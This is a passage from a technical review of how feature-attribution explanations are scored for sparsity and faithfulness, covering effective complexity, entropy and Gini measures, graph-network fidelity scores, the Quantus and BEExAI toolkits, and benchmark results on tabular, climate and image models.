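The arbitrary one-pixel map usually no longer gets a perfect score under this test. Fixing one irrelevant pixel rarely preserves the prediction, and since all the other pixels tie at zero, the search must add them in an arbitrary order. But the test can't distinguish a correct explanation from an arbitrary one if every ranking works equally well. For example, when the model averages a hundred features, holding any 81 of them fixed gives the same average error. The correct vector and the one-feature vector then have the same effective complexity, although their entropies are at opposite extremes.

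### A known function and a news text

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez first tried the measure on a function whose behaviour they knew:

f(x) = (2/3)·e^(x0 + x1) − x3·sin(x2) + x2

The function takes six variables between 0 and 1 but ignores the last two. They explained the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86). The table gives their results and the equivalent number of features, calculated from the function with a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients.

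| Method | Non-zero attributions | exp(H) | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3.2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Random attributions | 6 | – | 6 |

The first three methods correctly give the two unused variables zero attribution, so counting non-zero entries doesn't distinguish these methods. Effective complexity does, because x2 hardly matters once x3 is fixed at 0.99. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez approximate the remaining effect of x2 as 0.01·x2. The exact effect is larger, up to 0.17, but still small compared with the function's value of 1.40. Both gradient methods rank x2 fourth, so they can leave it free. Integrated Gradients ranks x2 second and x0 fourth, and leaving x0 free changes the output much more.

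The ranking reversed in the second test, which used a single news excerpt that a neural network had classified by topic. All three methods gave non-zero attributions to 25 words. Effective complexity was 17 for the plain gradient, 13 for gradient times input and 6 for Integrated Gradients.

As a check, the researchers kept the 17, 13 or 6 words selected by each method and replaced the rest with random words. The network predicted the same topic for 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts respectively. They took this as confirmation that the six words from Integrated Gradients were as informative as the longer selections. The similar percentages are not very surprising, because the definition had already set each length at the point where the average error fell below the same tolerance. The condition can also be loose, since the predicted topic changed for about a quarter of the altered texts.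 One function and one text are too few to rank the three methods in general.

### Choosing the tolerance

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez do not state the loss or the tolerance behind these numbers, but both can change the results. For the six-variable function, suppose l is the squared error and the free variables are independent and uniformly distributed. The effective complexities are then:

| Tolerance ε | Plain gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
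|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The middle row matches the published values. The methods tie at a stricter tolerance, and the two gradient methods differ at a looser one. At a tolerance of 0.2, the plain gradient needs only x0 and x1, the variables in the exponential term. Gradient times input also needs x3 because it ranks x3 above x0.

The choice of tolerance matters even more when the effect is spread over many features. In the model that averages a hundred features, all equal to 1, each free feature adds 0.005 to the average absolute error if it is set to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Effective complexity is then 99 with a tolerance of 0.01, 91 with 0.05, 81 with 0.1 and 51 with 0.25, and none of these values is the true size of the explanation.

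Carter and colleagues also had to choose a confidence threshold for their sufficient input subsets, but a confidence threshold is easier to interpret than a bound on average loss. Users of effective complexity could set ε according to the decision at stake, for example by using the change in credit score that would alter a loan offer. Where no such standard exists, reporting effective complexity at several tolerances shows whether a comparison depends on the choice of ε. The tolerance also limits only the average error, so some combinations of the free features can still change the prediction completely.

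Effective complexity takes longer to compute than entropy because it requires running the model repeatedly. Saifullah and colleagues reduced the number of runs by removing 1% of the features at a time, which also limits the precision of the count. In tasks with many predictions per document, such as labelling every word, they couldn't share model runs between predictions, because each explanation ranks the features differently.

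### When the measures disagree

Even measures that use only the attribution vector can rank two explanations differently by sparsity. Suppose explanation A gives one feature a share of 0.65 and four others 0.0875 each. Explanation B gives three features shares of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and gives the other two features zero.

| Measure | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index (high is sparse) | 0.45 | 0.42 | A |
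| Entropy complexity (low is sparse) | 1.13 | 1.10 | B |
| Equivalent number of features, exp(H) | 3.1 | 3.0 | B |
| Non-zero attributions | 5 | 3 | B |

A is sparser by the Gini index because of its single large entry. B is sparser by entropy because A's four small entries raise its entropy by more than the large one lowers it. If one explanation had at least as much weight as the other on its top k features for every k, any measure that meets the Robin Hood criterion would rank it as at least as sparse, so the two measures could not conflict. Here, A has more weight than B on its top feature (0.65 against 0.35) and on its top two (0.74 against 0.70), but less on its top three (0.83 against 1).

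Effective complexity can favour either A or B, depending on the tolerance. Suppose a model adds up separate contributions equal to these shares, and each free feature keeps or loses its contribution with equal probability. With a tolerance of 0.2 on the average absolute error, A needs one feature and B needs two. With a tolerance of 0.05, A needs four and B needs three.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) found a similar conflict with real models when they compared six methods on six image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Two of the methods, IDGI and their own ERIG, are variants of Integrated Gradients that change how each step along the path from the baseline divides its credit among the pixels. IDGI divides it in proportion to the squared gradients. ERIG keeps the division closer to equal unless some gradients are much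 larger than the rest. The table shows their scores, with entropy divided by ln N.

| Network | Entropy, IDGI | Entropy, ERIG | Gini, IDGI | Gini, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.891 | 0.875 | 0.835 | 0.747 |
| EfficientNet | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.939 | 0.896 | 0.794 | 0.713 |
| ViT-Base | 0.921 | 0.823 | 0.930 | 0.841 |
| EVA-02 | 0.940 | 0.864 | 0.886 | 0.798 |
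| DeiT3 | 0.918 | 0.852 | 0.913 | 0.818 |

ERIG was the sparsest of the six methods on every network when measured by entropy. The Gini index ranked IDGI sparsest on five networks, and ERIG came second or third. Myana and colleagues explain that IDGI produces a few extremely large values surrounded by fine-grained variation, while ERIG has no such peaks but a much quieter background. IDGI therefore resembles explanation A, and ERIG resembles B.

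That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because Myana and colleagues computed the two measures on differently rendered maps. They computed entropy on attributions converted to whole-number grey levels from 0 to 255, and the Gini index on a separate visualization. The difference must matter a lot for some methods. On ResNet101, ordinary Integrated Gradients had a normalized entropy of 0.998 and a Gini index of 0.70. No single map could have both scores. An entropy that close to the maximum requires nearly equal shares, which would keep the Gini index below 0.3 even for an image with a million pixels. One possible cause is that the conversion turned zero attribution into mid-grey, so pixels with no attribution still counted as having a substantial share.

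Myana and colleagues don't treat either measure as evidence of quality, because scrambling a map into random noise changes neither score. Despite their high Gini scores, IDGI's maps overlapped least with the objects in the images. Overlap with the object is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, but the faithfulness results didn't follow the Gini index either. On ViT-Base, IDGI's Gini index was 0.09 higher than ERIG's, but the classifier's average confidence as pixels were deleted in ranked order was almost the same (0.494 and 0.490).

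## Graph networks: comparing faithfulness at equal sparsity

Researchers who work on graph neural networks usually compare the faithfulness of different methods' explanations at the same sparsity, instead of scoring sparsity on its own. The input to a graph neural network is a set of nodes with edges between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and each node has features. Each layer updates every node by combining it with its neighbours, and the last layer classifies either single nodes or the whole graph. An explanation is a subset of the nodes, edges or node features, for example the group of atoms that makes a molecule toxic.

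### Two fidelity scores and a length

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) adapted several image-explanation methods to graphs. They judged the results partly by sparsity and partly by fidelity, which they defined as how much hiding the selected nodes affected the classification. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) measure sparsity as the share of the graph left out and use two fidelity scores, averaged over the test graphs. Fidelity+ is the drop in output when the selection is removed, also called comprehensiveness, and Fidelity− is the drop when only the selection is kept, also called sufficiency. The older names, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are safer because *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the plus sign for adding features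 and the minus sign for removing them.

Graphs also need a baseline for removed nodes. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), which introduced the SubgraphX method, sets the features of these nodes to zero instead of deleting the nodes, because deletion would change the graph's structure.

### Why one figure is not enough

A method can improve both its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by selecting more of the graph. *FlowX* (2022) notes that sparser explanations tend to have lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency scores, and therefore compares methods only at similar sparsity. Researchers usually plot a curve for each method, with sparsity on one axis and a fidelity score on the other.

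For example, suppose a graph has ten edges and a model outputs 0.3 if edge 1 is present, plus 0.6 if edge 2 or edge 3 is present, so the output for the whole graph is 0.9. Explainer A ranks the edges 1, 4, 2, 3, and explainer B ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4.

| Edges selected | Sparsity | Comprehensiveness, A | Comprehensiveness, B | Sufficiency, A | Sufficiency, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
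| 2 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The comprehensiveness curves cross. A is better at one edge, because removing edge 2 has no effect while edge 3 remains. B is better at two or three edges, and the two tie at four. The apparent winner therefore depends on whether a paper reports only the first row or only the second. On sufficiency, B is at least as good as A at every length.

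Image researchers use similar curves. A deletion curve plots the model's output as pixels are removed in order of importance, and an insertion curve plots it as they are added to a blank image in the same order. The comprehensiveness curve is the original output minus the deletion curve. These curves are commonly summarized by the area under them, which hides such crossings, much as ERASER's average over lengths does. For example, over the four lengths in the table, comprehensiveness averages 0.60 for B and 0.45 for A.

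Other summary scores also have problems. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the harmonic mean of comprehensiveness and one minus sufficiency. This score ignores size, so the whole graph gets 0.95, the same as B's three edges. *GStarX* (2022) multiplies comprehensiveness by sparsity, which reduces the whole graph's score to zero. But it also multiplies the sufficiency score by the share of the graph selected, so a very small explanation is barely penalized for being insufficient. A single irrelevant edge would get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, not much worse than the 0.06 for edges 2 and 3 together. *GStarX* also plots its results at eight sparsity levels.

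Equal sparsity isn't always a fair basis for comparison either. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey* (2022) points out that the same sparsity can affect inputs differently. If two bonds determine the class of a molecule, an explanation with 90% sparsity can contain just those two in a molecule with 20 bonds, but must include four irrelevant ones in a molecule with 60. Some methods also return an unranked set, so researchers can't cut it to a chosen size. For this reason, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compared SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer with other methods on samples where the sparsity happened to be similar.

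### Seven explainers against random selection

Yuan and colleagues compared seven methods with a random ranking on six datasets, at a sparsity of 0.6 or 0.7. The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for three of the datasets. Graph-SST2 contains sentences converted to graphs. BBBP contains molecules, some of which cross the blood-brain barrier. BA-2Motifs contains artificial graphs with one of two small shapes attached, and the shape determines the class.

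| Method | Graph-SST2 | BBBP | BA-2Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| SubgraphX | 0.32 / −0.03 | 0.45 / −0.02 | 0.86 / 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 / −0.01 | 0.20 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
| GNN-GI | 0.26 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.52 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 / −0.02 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.42 |
| PGExplainer | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| GNN-LRP | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.51 / 0.43 |
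| GNNExplainer | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.53 |

SubgraphX, developed by largely the same team, had the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets and led consistently across sparsity levels. GNNExplainer, one of the best-known methods, was barely better than random on Graph-SST2 and BA-2Motifs.

Most methods beat random selection, which Yuan and colleagues took as evidence that the scores work. They attributed most of the exceptions to the explainers, but some are hard to explain that way. On BA-2Motifs, PGExplainer's selections had the best sufficiency score of any method, yet removing them affected the network's output far less than removing random edges. On BA-Shapes, another artificial dataset, GNN-GI ranked the edges of the planted shapes well above the others (an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance), but its comprehensiveness was 0.17, slightly below the 0.19 for random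 selection. Either the network doesn't rely on the planted shapes, or removing them produces graphs on which its output means little.

### BAGEL: scoring weights as well as selections

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) compares nine explainers on four graph networks. Some explainers return a hard mask, which includes or excludes each node, and others return a soft mask, which gives each node a weight. The share of nodes left out is undefined for a soft mask, so the benchmark measures sparsity by entropy, which puts both kinds of mask on one scale.

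The main faithfulness test, RDT-fidelity, replaces the unselected features with values drawn from the rest of the data and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. The table shows results for APPNP, a network that classifies research papers in the Cora citation graph. The last column converts the entropy to the number of equally weighted nodes that would have the same entropy.

| Explainer | Mask | RDT-fidelity | Entropy | Equivalent nodes |
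|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | hard | 0.97 | 1.48 | 4.4 |
| PGM-Explainer | hard | 0.89 | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| GNNExplainer | soft | 0.65 | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | soft | 0.51 | 2.31 | 10.1 |
| Plain gradient | soft | 0.17 | 2.35 | 10.5 |
| Nothing selected | – | 0.16 | – | – |

Zorro was both the most faithful and the sparsest, so there was no trade-off here. The comparison with soft masks is less certain. In the benchmark's formula, a feature with a weight of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its value and takes the other nine tenths from the random replacement. Halving every weight would therefore lower the fidelity score but leave the entropy unchanged. The plain gradient scored almost the same as an empty explanation, but small weights could explain this just as well as a bad ranking. The entropies also cover only the nodes, whereas the fidelity test uses the masks over node features.

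Rathee and colleagues compared explainers on film reviews converted to graphs, whose node features are word embeddings that people can't read. They used the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, averaged over the same five lengths as in ERASER. The order of the explainers changed. With a network called GCN, the plain gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.39 and a sufficiency of 0.02, compared with −0.01 and 0.56 for GNNExplainer. With another network, GIN, GNNExplainer was close to the best (0.32 and 0.24). Rathee and colleagues concluded that no explainer was a clear winner.

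A third test shows that explanation length can distort a comparison even when the right answer is known. Rathee and colleagues connected each misclassified paper to ten decoys, retrained the network, and checked whether explanations of the corrected predictions included the decoys. On Cora with GCN, GNNExplainer's top 20 nodes included 84% of the decoys, and Zorro's explanations, which averaged 45 nodes, included 80%. Precision, the share of listed nodes that were decoys, was 0.42 for GNNExplainer and 0.19 for Zorro. Most of that gap comes from length, because a list of 45 nodes can't have a precision above 0.22 when there are only ten decoys.

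### Robust fidelity: removing only a little

The objection that heavily masked inputs are out-of-distribution is especially serious for graphs. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that may cause mutations, the accepted explanation can be a chemical group with only two edges. The sufficiency score then depends on the network's output for a two-edge fragment, although the network was trained only on whole molecules.

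Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give an example from MUTAG in which a wrong explanation scores better than the correct one on both measures. The correct explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.62 and a sufficiency of 0.63, while the wrong one, which left out the relevant group, had 0.70 and −0.03. In an example from BA-2Motifs, removing the correct shape changed the output by only 0.01. PGExplainer's low comprehensiveness on that dataset may therefore be due more to the test than to PGExplainer.

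For a graph G and a selection S, their correction keeps the altered graphs close to the originals:

robust comprehensiveness = f(G) − average f(G without a random 10% of S)

robust sufficiency = f(G) − average f(S plus a random 90% of the rest)

They averaged over 50 random draws, which took roughly 4 to 17 times as long as the original scores.

To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues started from known explanations, removed some correct edges and added some wrong ones. They calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of edits. The ideal correlation for comprehensiveness is −1, meaning the score falls as errors accumulate. With GCN, the original score's average correlations on four datasets ranged from −0.92 to 0.23, while the robust version's were all −0.99 or −1.00. With GIN, the robust version reached −1.00 on three datasets, but on the fourth, Tree-Grid, both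 versions had a correlation of +1.00, so worse explanations scored higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalizes poorly on that dataset, although its test accuracy there was 97%.

These results are strong evidence that the original scores can be badly misleading, but weaker evidence that the robust ones measure the right thing. Within each correlation, all the explanations had the same share of wrong edges, so the better ones were also longer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, like the originals, are best when the explanation is the whole graph. The results also depend on removing very little of the explanation. On the Tree-Cycles dataset, the correlation became positive when they removed more than 20%.

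Removing so little also makes the score greatly understate the importance of features that can substitute for each other. In the ten-edge example, suppose each selected edge disappears with probability 0.1. Selecting edge 1 gives a robust comprehensiveness of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Selecting edges 2 and 3 gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006, because the output changes only if both disappear. The pair accounts for twice as much of the output as edge 1 but gets a fifth of the score.

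### F-Fidelity: preparing the model for gaps

Removing even a small share of a large explanation can take out a lot of the input, and some models fail when the input is only slightly damaged. Blanking a random 10% of the pixels in CIFAR-100 images cut one ResNet's accuracy from 73% to 42%. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same team, addresses both problems. The team first trains a copy of the model further on randomly masked inputs, which kept that ResNet's accuracy at 73%. Because these masks are random, they can't leak the class. The team then removes a random half of the selected features, but never more than 10% of the input.

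They tested this on images, sensor readings and text, but not on graphs. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, assumed that more noise made it worse, and checked whether each score put the noisy versions in that order. The table shows rank correlations for comprehensiveness over explanation lengths from 5% to 95% of the image, where −1 is again ideal. ROAR is the test that retrains the model for each explainer.

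| Dataset and explainer | Original score | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity was the best or tied for best in each row, but it was far from perfect in two. On text, the original score was already almost perfect, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler score for models that tolerate missing features. The ranking test compares an explanation only with damaged copies of itself, which is easier than comparing two different methods. F-Fidelity also evaluates the retrained copy instead of the original model, and the two agree less often as the share of features masked during training rises.

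### Recovering the true length

F-Fidelity can also estimate how many features matter if the explainer ranks them correctly. Suppose 20 of 100 features matter, each lowers the output by 0.05 when removed, and the explainer ranks them first. The table shows the expected comprehensiveness when the test removes half of the top s features, up to a cap of 5 or 20.

| Length s | Cap of 5 | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
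| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Each curve rises, levels off and then falls. With a cap of 5, the flat part runs from 10, where the test reaches the cap, to 20, where irrelevant features begin to replace relevant ones among those removed. With a cap of 20, it runs from 20 to 40. Raising the cap moves one end from 10 to 40, while the other stays at 20, the true length.

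Zheng and colleagues proved that the score rises and falls in this way when features belong to distinct tiers of importance and the explainer ranks them by Shapley value. They also tested the score on coloured MNIST digits that filled 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the image, and could read the digit's share from the flat part of the curves. The transitions were gradual, which they attribute to digit pixels differing in importance. They counted every digit pixel as part of the true explanation, although a classifier may need only some of them. When importance declines steadily from one feature to the next, the curve has no clear flat part, and the length of the explanation again depends on a chosen cutoff.

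## Benchmarks that score sparsity and faithfulness together

Graph researchers usually compare explanations of equal length, but many other benchmarks score each method's sparsity and faithfulness separately. Their results differ on whether sparser methods tend to be less faithful. In a tabular benchmark the sparsest method was slightly less faithful than the best one, in a climate study the sparser methods were mostly more faithful, and among image explainers the pattern depended on the dataset. The scores also depend on the software, which doesn't always compute them as originally defined.

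### How two toolkits compute sparsity

Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes more than 35 measures. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) presents a toolkit for tabular data with nine measures. Both toolkits include the Gini index, under the name "sparseness", and an entropy-based measure of complexity.

Users of Quantus choose whether to take absolute values of the attributions and whether to normalize them. By default, the sparseness measure takes absolute values and divides them by the largest. Rescaling does not change the Gini index or entropy, so normalization affects these measures only if it does more than rescale. Taking absolute values matters more, because without this step attributions of 3 and −3 add up to zero, and the Gini formula divides by that sum. The developers warn in Quantus' *Getting Started* that both choices can significantly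 affect results.

Quantus also includes effective complexity, but not as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez defined it, which requires running the model. The toolkit counts the attributions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold, so the result depends only on the attribution vector. For the AND/OR vector (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), the count is 3 with a threshold below 1/6 and 1 with a threshold between 1/6 and 2/3. No threshold gives 2, the answer under the original definition. An arbitrary one-pixel map also gets the best possible count for any model, a weakness the original measure mostly avoids.

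With a very low threshold, the count is nearly useless. In Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics*, a threshold of 0.00001 counts all 50,176 pixels in 19 of 20 gradient maps and 50,175 in the other. The tutorial also lists entropies of 10.3 to 10.6 for gradient maps from the same kind of network, equivalent to about 31,000 to 39,000 equally weighted pixels.

BEExAI has a different problem with entropy, which is that its scores can't be compared across datasets. Its source code divides the entropy by d, the number of features, to keep the score between 0 and 1. Dividing by ln d would give evenly spread attributions a score of exactly 1, but dividing by d gives them ln d / d, which is 0.24 for nine features and only 0.05 for a hundred. A hundred equal attributions therefore get a better score than an explanation that concentrates on two features out of nine (0.08). Rankings within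 one dataset aren't affected, because d is the same for every method.

The Quantus developers point out that the metrics' original authors have not verified the toolkit's implementations. They add that a formula may not measure the quality it is meant to represent, and give the use of entropy to measure complexity as an example. Metric names can also be misleading, since "sufficiency" in Quantus refers to whether inputs with similar explanations have the same predicted class, not to the sufficiency score.

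### Tabular data: a small cost for LIME

Sithakoul and colleagues compared six methods for explaining a small neural network and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, on about 50 datasets. They computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 30% of features, with a baseline of zero. The table shows their results for the neural network on Diamonds, a regression dataset with nine features. The third column lists their entropy scores, converted to an equivalent number of equally weighted features. The last column gives Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, which is the correlation between summed attributions and changes in output.

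| Method | Gini index | Equivalent features | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 2.1 | 0.101 | 0.078 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 5.7 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.48 | 5.7 | 0.110 | 0.068 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 5.9 | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 6.3 | 0.077 | 0.110 | 0.30 |
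| Kernel SHAP | 0.44 | 6.3 | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.77 |

LIME was by far the sparsest, which Sithakoul and colleagues expected because its surrogate is a sparse linear model. It was slightly less faithful than the sampled Shapley values on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the gap was larger on the faithfulness correlation. The other five methods were almost as sparse as one another, but their comprehensiveness ranged from 0.077 to 0.110. Across all six, the rank correlation between the Gini index and comprehensiveness was −0.03, so sparsity did not predict faithfulness. With XGBoost, LIME again had a much higher Gini index than the Shapley values (0.79 and 0.61), but nearly the same comprehensiveness (0.197 and 0.199).

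Counting wins across all the datasets makes the contrast look sharper. For neural networks, LIME had the best Gini index on 73% of datasets, while Shapley values were best on more than 59% by each of four faithfulness measures. No other method was best on more than 12% of datasets by any of those four measures. But these counts don't show how large the differences were, and some on Diamonds were tiny.

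The choice of faithfulness measure also matters. On Diamonds, the plain gradient was worst by all three measures in the table but had the best infidelity score (the squared error in predicting output changes), though the six infidelity scores ranged only from 0.098 to 0.107. Across datasets, the plain gradient had the best infidelity for neural networks 45% of the time. Shanklin and colleagues proved that faithfulness criteria can rank explanations in opposite orders, and these results are examples of that happening in practice.

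For regression, Sithakoul and colleagues ranked features by absolute attribution and measured the absolute change in output, because a prediction such as a price can move in either direction. For classification, they kept the signs. Suppose a classifier's attributions are 5, −4 and 1. The second feature counts nearly as much as the first in the Gini index, but ranks last in a removal test that keeps the signs. The sparsity and faithfulness scores are then based on different measures of feature importance.

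### Climate maps: sparser and more faithful

In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues compared explainable AI (XAI) methods on two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, that identify the decade of a simulated global temperature map. They converted every measure to a skill score, where 0 means no better than a random explanation and 1 means perfect.

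For the fully connected network, the most faithful methods were Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons in each layer. These methods had faithfulness skills of up to 0.6. Their explanations were also sparser, with a better Gini index than those of the plain gradient and its variants, which average gradients over noisy inputs or noisy networks.

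Multiplying by the input probably explains much of this. Suppose a model computes x1 + x2, the standardized input is (2, 0.1), and the baseline is 0, the average. The gradient is (1, 1), with a Gini index of 0. Gradient times input is (2, 0.1), with an index of 0.45, and these values are exactly how much the output falls when each feature is reset to the baseline. Multiplying therefore makes the attributions both sparser and more accurate here. But as Bommer and colleagues note, it also gives no credit to a grid point at its average temperature, even if the network relies on that temperature being average. The same methods also did well on ROAD, which interpolates the missing values, so their results don't depend only on using the average as a baseline.

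There were exceptions with the convolutional network. A composite version of LRP, which applies different rules to different types of layer, was sparser and more stable but less faithful. Another version, which considers only positive contributions, was not sparser than the gradient methods. DeepSHAP was also less faithful on this network. On both networks, the gradient methods did better on a separate test that randomizes the network's weights and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation could therefore score well on sparsity and faithfulness without responding strongly to changes in the model.

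Entropy hardly distinguished any of the methods from a random explanation. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to the variability of climate data, but the scale of the score probably matters as much. A map of 13,680 grid points with uniformly random values has an entropy of about 9.33, and the skill score is 1 − H/9.33, so halving the equivalent number of points adds only 0.07. A map that spreads its weight evenly over 35% of the grid and gives the rest none has a skill of 0.48 by the Gini index, close to the highest sparseness skill for the fully connected network (0.47), but only 0.09 by entropy. The methods' low entropy skill scores could therefore come from maps considerably more concentrated than random ones.

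### Image explanations based on groups of pixels

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, introduced a method that looks for groups of pixels with a joint effect on the output. It has four steps:

1. Start from a pixel with a high Integrated Gradients attribution in one region of the image, identified by a segmentation model.
2. Compute how much the effect of each other pixel depends on the starting pixel, using a second derivative. For x1 + x2 this derivative is 0, and for x1·x2 it is 1.
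3. Add the pixels with the largest derivatives until the group reaches a size limit, then repeat in other regions to form five groups.
4. Score each group by adding up gradients along the path from the baseline to the image.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets with five other methods on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. Archipelago and MoXI look for interactions between image segments or patches, while CAFO and CASO optimize changes to groups of features. The table averages the results over four networks. A higher ROAD score is better in this table, but Bommer and colleagues report the area under the curve, for which lower is better.

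| Method | ImageNet Gini | ImageNet ROAD | CUB Gini | CUB ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Archipelago | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| MoXI | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| CASO | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CAFO | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On ImageNet, the sparser methods were almost always more faithful, and the rank correlation between average sparsity and average faithfulness was 0.93. On CUB it was only 0.35, mainly because of Archipelago and Integrated Gradients. The two methods differed most on the VGG network, where Archipelago had a Gini index of 0.92 against 0.67 for Integrated Gradients, but a ROAD score of 0.06 against 0.61. Archipelago gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so its maps can be sparse simply because they leave most segments blank, which doesn't make them faithful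 if the blank segments contain what the network uses.

Comparisons between methods can't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the methods also rank pixels differently. Mehrotra and colleagues provide more direct evidence by varying the size limit within one method, H-Sets. The table shows their results for MobileNet, a compact network, on ImageNet.

| Maximum features per group | Gini index | ROAD |
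|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The shortest explanations had the highest ROAD score, so shortening them did not reduce measured faithfulness. Mehrotra and colleagues still chose a limit of 2,000 because the shortest explanations omitted visual context. This choice is a judgement about what people find clear, which the ROAD score does not support.

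Two other experiments show that sparsity and faithfulness can change separately. When H-Sets started from random pixels instead of those with high attributions, its explanations for CUB stayed about as sparse (the average Gini index remained about 0.91) but became less faithful (the ROAD score fell from 0.63 to 0.52). When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the segmentation model, the maps for CUB became sparser on every network (with an average Gini index of 0.96) but less faithful on three of the four. They suggest that overly sparse maps may discard relevant evidence. Faithfulness could also have fallen because segmentation affects which pixels enter the groups as well as how many.

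### Removing weights from the network

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights, neurons or whole channels, before or after training. *Smaller is Better*, the traffic-sign study, scored three gradient-based explanation methods by both ROAD and the Gini index. It reports that pruning improved both faithfulness and sparsity, and argues that pruning requires less computation than adversarial training to obtain clear explanations.

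But a network with fewer weights doesn't necessarily rely on fewer features. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one computing x1 + x2 and the other x1 − x2, and outputs their sum, 2x1. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of 0, the attributions are (2, 0), the sparsest possible. Pruning the second neuron leaves x1 + x2. The output at (1, 1) is still 2, but the attributions are now (1, 1), with a Gini index of 0, because the second neuron's −x2 no longer cancels the first neuron's x2.

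Any improvement from pruning is therefore an empirical result about particular networks and pruning methods. Pruning, like adversarial training, changes the model, so the explanations describe a new one. The pruned network may have a higher ROAD score because it is easier to explain, or its accuracy may fall faster when pixels are missing.

### How sparsity can distort the faithfulness score

Researchers need to know whether a faithfulness measure works before they use it to judge how much sparsity reduces faithfulness. *Quantus* (2022) shows that the value used to replace removed pixels can influence how a faithfulness test ranks explanation methods. An explanation's sparsity can also affect its faithfulness score.

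The faithfulness correlation can be undefined for a sparse explanation that is perfect. In the Quantus tutorial, the test draws 100 random groups of 224 pixels from an image of 50,176, so each group has a 1 in 224 chance of including any given pixel. Suppose a model uses only one pixel, and the explanation correctly gives that pixel all the weight. There is a 64% chance that no group includes it. If that happens, the attributions in every group sum to zero and the correlation is undefined.

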